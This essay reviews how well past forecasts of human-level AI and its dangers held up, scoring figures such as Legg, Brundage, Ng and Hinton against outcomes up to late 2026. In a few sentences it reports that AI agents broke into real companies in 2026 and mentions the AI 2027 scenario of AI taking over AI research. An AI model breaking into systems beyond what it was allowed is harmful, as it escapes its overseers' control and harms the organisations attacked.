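Hinton and Bengio began to worry only after chatbots had surprised them, but some prominent researchers had taken superintelligence seriously for years. In May 2015, Scott Alexander listed a dozen of them in his Slate Star Codex reply to the articles that quoted Ng and LeCun. He included only leading AI scientists who had argued more than once that superintelligence might come soon or might be extremely dangerous. Ten were living, and the other two were Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good.

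### Did worried researchers expect AI sooner?

Alexander concluded that the two camps often gave similar dates for human-level AI and disagreed mainly about when to start preparing. He named Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Stuart Armstrong as worried people who gave late dates. Armstrong worked on AI risk at Bostrom's institute and had given the latest date in his own collection of forecasts. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft appeared in headlines as a voice of calm, and he compared fear of an automated receptionist taking over the world to expecting a kite to evolve into a jumbo jet. But he told the radio network NPR that the stakes justified some work even if the chance was small.

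This finding fits some people better than others. Toby Walsh, who was fairly relaxed, expected threatening AI between 2045 and 2055. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who was on Alexander's list, gave a similar date. He expected human-level machines by 2040 and looked forward to them as humanity's heirs. Ng and Brooks, however, talked about centuries, which nobody on the list did. The list can't be used to test the finding, because expecting superintelligence soon was one way to get on it.

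### Russell and the physicist who said "moonshine"

Stuart Russell did not expect AI especially soon. He told Etzioni in 2016 that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. His general argument for addressing the risks did not depend on when AI would arrive. He argued that AI will probably succeed, that success without constraints brings huge risks as well as benefits, and that researchers should ask what they can do now. He compared this to fusion research, where containing the reaction is a central part of the job.

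Russell objected most to confident claims that advanced AI was centuries away. In November 2014 he replied to an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), using the example of Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a report sent from London on 11 September and printed in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, has Rutherford dismissing hopes of atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the day after the report was sent.

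Rutherford's mistake was narrower than the story suggests. He was right that firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released, but wrong to think that no other method would turn up. He also knew how much energy the nucleus held, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* notes that he feared people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

The one-day gap is also misleading because it measures only how long the idea took. The physicist Edward Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the method Szilard first wanted to use was wrong. Szilard demonstrated a reaction in uranium in 1939, and the first bombs followed in 1945. That was twelve years after the speech, which left some time to prepare, but far less than centuries.

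People repeat Rutherford's remark because it turned out to be wrong, and they rarely mention the many correct dismissals of perpetual-motion machines. Still, it shows that when a problem needs a new idea, an expert's failure to see a solution is weak evidence that none exists.

Claiming that human-level AI is centuries away requires a lot of confidence. Someone who is 95% sure that it won't arrive within 100 years, and who thinks it equally likely to arrive in any year, must put the chance at about 0.05% a year. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 2013 estimate by Fallenstein and Mennen that uses almost no knowledge of AI except the age of the field. In the simplest version of their approach, if researchers have worked for *t* years without success, the chance of success in the next *s* years is *s*/(*t* + *s*). The field was about 60 years old in 2013, so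 this gives a 50% chance that a clear sign of imminent human-level AI will appear by 2073, and an 18% chance that one will appear by 2026.

The formula would assign the same probability to perpetual motion after 60 years of failure, so nobody should rely on it alone. But a researcher who gives a far lower probability needs a good reason. Ng and Brooks mostly listed things that programs could not yet do, and programs learned to do much of this within ten years.

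Russell sometimes overstated his side. *Book Review* (2020), Alexander's discussion of Russell's *Human Compatible*, quotes Russell as saying he had "yet to see" a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk. Russell also collected some remarks by well-known AI researchers under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". That heading is too harsh on LeCun, whose reply that designers can add safeguards was reasonable, though incomplete.

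### Five to five hundred years

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", used to say that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away. David McAllester, a machine learning professor on Alexander's list, quoted this with approval and argued that such uncertainty was a reason to think about safety. If each doubling of the wait is equally likely (5 to 10 years, 10 to 20, and so on), half the probability falls in the first 50 years. Someone this uncertain would therefore give human-level AI about even odds of arriving within a working lifetime, which supports McAllester's argument.

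McCarthy gave a range that could hardly turn out wrong, so he deserves little credit for accuracy. McAllester made more testable predictions. He thought the "singularity" could come within a couple of decades and described two milestones on the way. First, people would converse easily with computers and would notice when automated help became truly helpful. Later, a computer would be able to improve itself repeatedly. The first milestone came with ChatGPT and the second has not arrived, so he has the order right so far. He also expected early general AI to be safe enough to serve as a test bed. Researchers have learned a great deal about safety from this year's agents, but the agents broke into real companies in the process.

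Two others on the list gave timelines that have not yet run out. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote that an intelligence explosion would come "within the next few decades" if trends continued. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, saw a significant chance of human-level AI within his listeners' lifetimes. Alexander gives a more exact date for Sutton, near the middle of the century, but takes it second-hand from a book by the broadcaster Glenn Beck.

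Schmidhuber also suggested a way to make self-improvement safe. His "Gödel machine" would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change served its original goal. AI companies don't build their systems this way, and nobody can produce such a proof for a large language model.

Good and Turing, the two people on the list who had died, made its clearest forecasting errors. Good estimated in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the twentieth century, which was at least 26 years too early. Alexander quotes the definition of the term from Good's paper but not this estimate. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a program would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. Programs could not do that reliably until about two decades after 2000.

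### Shane Legg's mid-2020s

Shane Legg made the boldest forecast on the list. He co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for about $500 million. The forecast Alexander quotes comes from Despres's undated *Interview with Shane Legg*. The interview mentions Legg's 2008 thesis and calls the mid-2010s "the middle of the next decade", so it probably dates from 2008 or 2009, well before the period of the dismissals. Alexander's wording is accurate but combines Legg's answers to two separate questions.

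Legg explained his reasoning in a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest supercomputers over 50 years and expected the growth to continue, to about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power would probably not hold AI back and that the remaining problem was finding the right algorithms. He saw hints in the brain, since neuroscientists had found that it learns from rewards in much the same way as some programs do. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models that could perform the function of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

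He was roughly right about what the models would do but wrong about which methods would produce them. He hoped for powerful models that generate sequences, which fairly describes GPT-3. His candidate methods included deep belief networks and "liquid computation", but language models grew out of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

| Legg's forecast | What happened | Verdict |
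|---|---|---|
| Mainstream demand for machine learning skills around 2015 | Large companies were competing for researchers | Right |
| A supercomputer at about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 | 4.4 × 10^17 in 2020, 10^18 in 2022 | Two years late |
| An AI boom around 2020, then a decade of rapid progress | GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in late 2022, very fast progress in 2026 | Roughly right so far |
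| By the end of 2019, one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language | DeepMind's Gato in 2022, without hearing | About three years late |
| Human-level AI in the mid-2020s | Disputed | Probably late |
| Many people will not accept that it has happened | Many reject OpenAI's claim | Could hardly fail |
| Risks become practically important after that | Agents broke into companies in July 2026 | Good timing, doubtful order |
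| Things get "really crazy" between 2025 and 2040 | | Too vague to score |

How well the main forecast has held up depends on what counts as human-level. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia agreed. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports two objections. Walsh was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that AGI has no definition stable enough to settle the matter.

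Legg had foreseen this argument, but correctly predicting that sceptics would object does not show that they are wrong. His own test is more useful. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he would accept a system as AGI if it matched people on a wide range of mental tasks and critics then searched for ordinary tasks on which it failed and found none. This test is almost the same as Walsh's challenge. Today's models would probably fail it, since they are still poor at learning on the job. Legg had pointed out a closely related gap in 2023, that models lacked anything like human memory for specific recent events.

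Legg has not claimed to have been proved right. In his latest forecast, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gives even odds that "minimal AGI", an AI that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform, will arrive by 2028. He expects "full AGI", which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. But OpenAI's agents have already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so progress has not followed that order. Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'*.

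Legg's probabilities were more cautious than what he said in the interview. In 2009 he gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced AI, objected in the comments that anyone giving such a narrow range should explain why other experts disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and machine learning, and that most of those he had asked shared his view, though he admitted that his sample might be biased. His forecast was bold even compared with those of other enthusiasts. People at a 2009 conference on AGI gave 2040 as their median date for an even chance that AI would pass a Turing test, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

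At the end of 2011, Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. Its peak was in 2025 and its mean in 2028. If the curve starts at the beginning of 2012, it gives human-level AI about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and 74% by the end of 2030. The table compares how he and an imaginary sceptic who said 1% for both dates would score on each question.

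| Question | Legg's Brier score | Sceptic's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by the end of 2026, if it has not arrived | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| By the end of 2030, if it arrives | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| By the end of 2030, if it does not | 0.55 | 0.0001 |

Unless Brockman is right about Astra, the sceptics have so far been more accurate than Legg on this question, but that could change within four years.

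Legg also described how AI safety might stand in the early 2020s. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported the scenario Legg presented to about 50 people in London on Halloween 2009. Many groups would be working on brain-like AI, and the promising ones would get access to enormous computers. Nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such systems friendly, and superintelligence might then appear suddenly. No superintelligence appeared, but the rest of the scenario describes 2022 well.

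### The case for scale

Legg told Patel that he had formed his view around 2001, after reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He expected computing power and the world's data to grow exponentially for decades. This growth would make algorithms that could use both more valuable, and better algorithms would in turn attract more spending on computers and data. He thought that by the 2020s researchers could train a program on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

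In 2015, Ng drew the opposite conclusion from the amount of text that translation programs needed. Legg thought the amount didn't matter if somebody could supply the text, and his view proved more accurate over the next ten years.

OpenAI's founders made similar bets. In December 2014, a year before he co-founded the company, Ilya Sutskever told a machine learning conference that a very big neural network trained on a large enough data set was guaranteed to succeed. He was mainly talking about tasks such as translation, where each training example comes with the right answer. OpenAI's December 2015 announcement gave no date for human-level AI and described its timing as hard to predict.

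In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in "AI and Compute" that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every three and a half months. They argued that people should prepare for systems far more capable than those of the time. That advice was sound, but the trend could not last. Eight more years at that pace would have multiplied the computing power by hundreds of millions. Even if computing had become a hundred times cheaper, a run that cost $1 million in 2018 would now cost trillions. Amodei and Hernandez knew that cost would eventually slow the growth, and claimed only that nobody should be confident it would stop soon.

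Computing power still grew very fast. Astra's training used more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to Fried. A modern AI chip can do at least 10^15 low-precision calculations per second, so 100,000 of them can in theory reach the 10^20 that Legg expected before 2030. Supercomputer rankings use a stricter measure, counting only high-precision calculations, and the record in late 2024 was only about 1.7 × 10^18 per second.

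### Miles Brundage grades himself

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, was one of the few people on either side to publish short-term forecasts with percentages and later grade them. He published the forecasts in January 2017 and graded them a year later, with help from two outside experts, in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018).

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome |
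|---|---|---|
| Nobody will have built human-level AI | 95% | True |
| No human will beat AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True |
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% of a professional tester's | 80% | True |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True |
| Much better than human play in Labyrinth, a set of 3D games | 60% | True |
| A program will match an earlier one on Atari with 5% of the data | 70% | True |
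| Much better than human play in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | 70% | False |
| An impressive advance in carrying skills from one task to another | 70% | False |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False |
| A deep learning program among the top three in a StarCraft contest | 60% | False |

Brundage gave himself a Brier score of 0.22. He had decided to leave out a twelfth forecast, about which techniques would produce the advance in carrying skills between tasks, but his published calculation includes it. Without it the score is 0.21. Without the forecast about human-level AI, which he called a "freebie", it is 0.23. All three scores are only slightly better than the 0.25 he would have scored by always answering 50%.

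His confidence was about right, since his probabilities added up to nearly eight correct forecasts and he had seven. But all four failures came from expecting too much progress. He partly excused this by noting that many of his forecasts set only a minimum, so faster progress could not have made them wrong. He also admitted relying on a few optimistic experts for speech recognition and *Montezuma's Revenge*. An OpenAI program beat the average human score in that game in late 2018, about a year after his deadline.

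Brundage did best when he extrapolated an existing trend, as with the Atari scores. Even there, much of the improvement came from greater computing power. The program that reached a median of 434% used far more of it than earlier programs had. The best result with comparable resources was 223%, which would have made his first two Atari forecasts false. He had not ruled out extra computing power, so it is fair to count those forecasts as correct.

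One forecast was still open when he wrote. He had given even odds that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar did so that December, though the company didn't announce it until January. Counting this result leaves his average at 0.21.

### How many bold forecasters does it take?

Anyone looking back from 2026 for a person who named the right decade will find Legg, but would probably have found somebody even if none of the bold forecasters knew anything. Suppose each forecaster picks a year at random from 2015 to 2044, and a forecast counts as right if it falls within a year of the event. Each then has about a one-in-ten chance of being right, and a group of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one success. Alexander's list had ten living members, and far more people than that have predicted human-level AI.

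Legg's forecast is less likely to have been a lucky guess because he also described steps along the way, and several of them came roughly when he expected. Those steps aren't independent successes, since faster computers made the boom more likely. He also spent those years building the technology, and he told Patel that DeepMind may have sped progress up a bit. His argument about data would be the most impressive part of the forecast if he had published it at the time. But his 2009 post discusses computing power and neuroscience at length without mentioning the growth of data, so the evidence for that argument is his own recollection in 2023.

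## What separated the better judgments from the worse

Legg stands out partly because people looked for bold forecasters after the AI boom had begun. Any search for the habits of good judges has the same weakness, so the table lists failures alongside successes. "Flat" means that the speaker gave no probability.

| Claim | Kind | Date | Form | Basis | Outcome by December 2026 | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
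| Ng, 2015: evil AI is perhaps centuries off, and nobody can usefully work on it yet | Timeline, priority | None | Flat | Limits of current methods | Useful work was possible; timeline looks poor | Now speaks of decades |
| Etzioni, 2016: superintelligence is beyond the foreseeable horizon | Timeline, priority | After 2041 | Flat | Survey of colleagues | Open, looks weaker | Listed warning signs in 2020 |
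| Etzioni's 80 Fellows, 2016: no superintelligence within ten years | Timeline | 2026 | Flat | Not given | Right | |
| 2016 survey: dates for 32 tasks | Timeline | Various | Probabilities | Not given | Total about right, mathematics decades early, robots late | HLMI date 13 years earlier by 2023 |
| Walsh's AI experts, 2017: even odds of HLMI by 2061 | Timeline | 2061 | Probabilities | Not given | Open | |
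| LeCun, 2017: no secretive company will build human-level AI in five years | Timeline | 2022 | Flat | Limits of current methods | Right | Made a new five-year claim in 2023 |
| LeCun, 2016–2019: machines will not seek power unless people build that in | Motive | None | Flat | Machines did not evolve | Looks wrong about harmful steps, unsettled about survival | |
| Brooks, 2014: dangerous AI is centuries off | Timeline | None | Flat | Limits of current methods | Looks poor | |
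| Brooks, 2018: home robots and driverless taxis will come slowly | Timeline | 2022–2035 | Flat | Past adoption | Mostly right so far | Minor |
| Chollet, 2017: no runaway self-improvement, superhuman AI over centuries | Method, timeline | None | Flat | Comparison with brains and science | No explosion yet; "centuries" looks poor | Expects agents to transform most of the economy |
| Jordan, 2018: machines are very far from imitating human intelligence | Timeline, priority | None | Flat | Limits of current methods | Poor for reasoning | |
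| Hinton, 2015: no human-level AI before 2070 | Timeline | 2070 | Flat | Not given | Open, looks poor | Superintelligence between 2029 and 2044 |
| Hinton, 2016: AI will beat radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | Timeline | 2021–2026 | Flat | Recent success with images | Advice to stop training was wrong | Admits the error |
| Bengio, 2018: takeover scenarios are science fiction | Motive, timeline | None | Flat | Limits of current methods | Looks worse | Human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, from 2023 |
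| Russell, 2014–2017: badly chosen objectives make capable machines dangerous | Motive | None | Flat | Mathematics of optimisation | Supported on a small scale | |
| Legg, 2009–2011: human-level AI in the mid-2020s | Timeline | 2025–2028 | Probabilities | Computing trends | Probably late, boom roughly on time | Even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 |
| Brundage, 2017: eleven short forecasts | Timeline | End of 2017 | Probabilities | Trends and expert opinion | Seven right | Trusted such forecasts less |

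### Dates and probabilities

Sceptics did best when they limited their predictions to a short, stated period. LeCun, Brooks and all 80 of Etzioni's Fellows ruled out particular achievements for up to about ten years, and almost none of these happened in that time. The sceptical claims that look worst mostly gave no specific date. Ng, for example, spoke of hundreds or thousands of years. Brooks made both kinds of claim, so the difference depends more on the kind of claim than on who made it.

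A prediction that something won't happen soon is also easier to get right, because most new things don't happen in any given five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease that the institute put to 169 specialists and superforecasters in 2022. On the 38 questions that now have answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. A sceptic who answers "not in the next five years" to everything is following much the same rule and deserves about as much credit.

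Dates are still valuable because they let people find out they were wrong. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going, and wondered what "expert" could then mean. Over about two decades he collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, asking them for probabilities of outcomes that could be checked later. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that they did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that projected past trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-read outsiders.

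Later work was more encouraging. A US intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, and Sarma and colleagues say it showed that organisers who score forecasts can find people and methods that do substantially better than average. They want similar tournaments for AI milestones 6 to 24 months away.

Tetlock also found that people who explained everything through one big idea did worse than people who drew on many. AI fits this rule poorly, because Legg and OpenAI's founders relied heavily on the idea that more computing power and data would keep producing better programs, and they did better than the sceptics, who raised many different objections. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, thinks the best AI forecasters predicted capabilities well simply by taking trend lines seriously "even if they sound sci-fi". This agrees with Tetlock's finding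 about formulas and with Brundage's better results where he could extend a trend.

### Missing methods

Ng, Brooks, Jordan and Bengio all inferred that human-level AI was far off from what programs could not yet do. Yudkowsky criticized this inference in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He found that articles by heads of AI laboratories gave the same reasons for expecting a long wait: they did not know how to build human-level AI, their present work was very hard, and they saw every day how stupid their programs were. He replied that researchers would feel this way until shortly before somebody succeeded. He argued that their current project would always feel hard, because companies don't pay engineers large salaries for easy work, and that tools improve quickly. When he asked on Twitter how old a result had to be before one computer science graduate could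 reproduce it in a week, the most common answer was five years.

Yudkowsky's historical examples came from other technologies. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% sure uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran one. These examples have the same weakness as the story of Rutherford's "moonshine", because people remember the inventors who were wrong more readily than those who were right. Yudkowsky accepted that people had also said "decades" when flight really was decades away. He argued that not knowing how to do something feels the same two years before success as fifty years before.

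The essay describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than they had spoken before. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named the Winograd schemas, puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50% to 60% of the puzzles right, and the panellist who named them felt "quite confident" that no technique would bring programs to 80% or 90% in two years.

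The prediction that programs would not reach 80% within two years was right. Yudkowsky wrote about it with about a year left, after an unexpected advance that did not reach 80%. The best programs were still well below that mark when the two years ended, around the close of 2018. They reached 90.1% in November 2019.

The Winograd answer was excellent, although people usually retell this story as an embarrassment for the experts. The question asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing, so a good answer had to be just beyond the limit, and this one was about a year beyond it. The panellist understood the near future of language programs well, but that knowledge did not extend much further. Three years after programs solved the puzzles, anyone could hold a conversation with ChatGPT.

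Yudkowsky inferred from the silence that the panel's long timelines did not come from any model of progress. He reasoned that somebody who knows what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to name things that are impossible in two. This is a strong argument against confident long forecasts, although people may also hesitate to answer because they dislike being wrong in public.

Yudkowsky thought social pressure explained much of the public calm. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky believed AI researchers were watching one another in the same way. He expected experts to keep disagreeing even after it became respectable to say that human-level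 AI was close. Experts still disagree, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows. Bengio, though, attributes his own earlier calm more to wanting to believe that his work was good than to fear of looking foolish.

One reader of the essay used a die to explain why someone can sensibly repeat the same forecast for years. If you are rolling a twenty-sided die until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 more rolls, however many you have already made. If human-level AI had a 1-in-20 chance of arriving each year, a forecaster could honestly keep saying "twenty years, on average" for decades. But the same forecaster would have to put the chance of its arriving within two years at almost 10% (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975), and few of the dismissals allowed for that possibility.

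Forecasters do tend to place human-level AI about the same number of years away, whenever they are writing. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 forecasts spanning six decades, and more than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years ahead. As the die example shows, this habit doesn't prove ignorance. Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts gave much the same dates as everyone else, which is more damaging to the forecasters' credibility because expertise ought to change the answer. But that finding compares the predicted dates, not their accuracy, and many of those dates have not arrived.

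### Building a system and getting people to use it

The table partly supports Brooks's distinction between capability and deployment. The researchers of 2016 were decades too pessimistic about what AI could do in mathematics, while Hinton expected hospitals to be able to do without radiologists much too soon. Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a forecasting tournament on AI progress that offered prize money. Forecasters underestimated progress on standard tests of AI but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

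Nardo finds the same thing in Daniel Kokotajlo's record. In his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo correctly forecast that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves, then act as agents, but most of his political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts failed. Nardo worries that AI's future increasingly depends on politics and economics, where the people with the best records have no special skill.

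Recent adoption of AI fits the pattern less well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Robots are late in capability as well as in deployment. The table would therefore support a division between early software and late physical machines at least as well. Radiology does not fit that division either, since reading a scan is a software task and radiologists are still in demand. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

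### Specialists and generalists

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament lets us compare specialists directly with superforecasters, who usually have no training in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages.

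| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both the specialists and the superforecasters, but the specialists' forecasts were closer. Across all 38 questions, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups, and on climate technology the specialists were further off. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32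 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

In both fields, the specialists expected more from the technology than the generalists did. Because AI advanced quickly and hydrogen did not, this made the specialists more accurate than the generalists about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from enthusiasm that happened to turn out right.

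Other evidence suggests that specialists learn faster from results. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted AI systems' scores on standard tests. Both groups underestimated progress at first, and some results fell in "the far right tail" of what they had thought possible. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

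Being a machine learning researcher did not always make forecasts more accurate. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved such a problem less than two years after the survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists, came closer. Its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. Help from AI is an easier condition, so the two forecasts differ less than they seem to.

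The mostly junior professionals whom Epoch AI describes made even better forecasts, though over a shorter period. They expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2025, and the best result was 40.7%. But on a test of hacking skill, they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. They probably followed the newest models closely, which may help more than seniority.

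The researchers of 2016 knew something about which tasks AI would manage first. When Levermore randomly shuffled their predicted dates among the 32 tasks, the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and with his verdicts the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27, so the researchers' advantage over chance is real but smaller than his result suggested.

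Combining forecasts worked better than choosing between specialists and generalists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median of everyone's answers beat the individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. A journalist in 2015 would probably have served readers better by reporting the median of twenty researchers' predicted dates than by reporting any one famous researcher's opinion.

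### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd's October 2026 review covers a period in which almost everyone underestimated AI. Superforecasters and the public did so the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. In March 2025, Todd had argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. That August he forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics by December 2027.

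Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a program's score doubles every six months, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same rate of progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who looks only at the two-point gain will expect the score to go from 10% to 12%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate.

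Other forecasters made the same mistake with coding tests. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The set had only 15 problems, and earlier models had solved three between them, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast soon after the survey closed by solving five.

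A scenario that many people considered extreme came closer. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario described, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. These assessments come mostly from the forecasters themselves, and the scenario's most dramatic events are set at dates that have not yet arrived.

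Todd's results show that people expected too little progress in 2025 and 2026, but they don't show that the boldest forecast is usually the best. Any bold forecaster will look good after eighteen months of acceleration. In 2017, all four of Brundage's failures came from expecting too much, as did the car executives' failed promises.

### Dates as answers to questions about danger

Etzioni and Ng answered questions about danger by predicting when advanced AI would arrive, although Muehlhauser, Bostrom and Hinton had expected it to arrive late and were still seriously worried. Predicting dates well does not seem to give anyone special authority on danger either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on 38 short-term questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With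 so few questions, and only some of them about AI, the test could have missed a weak link. But the results are no reason to trust LeCun about danger because he was right about 2022, or Bengio because he foresaw agents.

### Changing one's mind

Hinton, Bengio and Ng all shortened their timelines, and their new dates look more plausible than their old ones. Like them, most experts were surprised by the progress in language models in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. Douglas Hofstadter, who had warned about the Winograd puzzles, also changed his views.

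Most forecasters change their views slowly. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 specialists and superforecasters gave two ratings, about nine months apart, of AI's likely effect on society by 2040. The scale had ten levels, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants moved by no more than one level, and 11% lowered their rating by more than one level.

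The same survey shows how quickly a cautious forecast can become outdated. Respondents predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours for specialists and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

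By then the superforecasters expected faster progress on this measure than the specialists did. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour tasks reliably was 2028, compared with 2030 for specialists and 2037 for the public. Steinhardt had seen the reverse in 2023, so which group expects faster progress can change.

The most useful revisions came with a reason. Todd named the two mistakes that had made his forecasts too low, and Bengio explained which of his assumptions ChatGPT had overturned. Hinton has given several explanations for his error about radiologists, which makes it harder to know what he learned from it.

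### Money and reputation

Having something to gain does not separate the good forecasts from the bad ones, because people on every side did. Car executives and AI company leaders both had money to raise. The car executives' promises failed badly, while Todd finds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who read the AI leaders' "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well.

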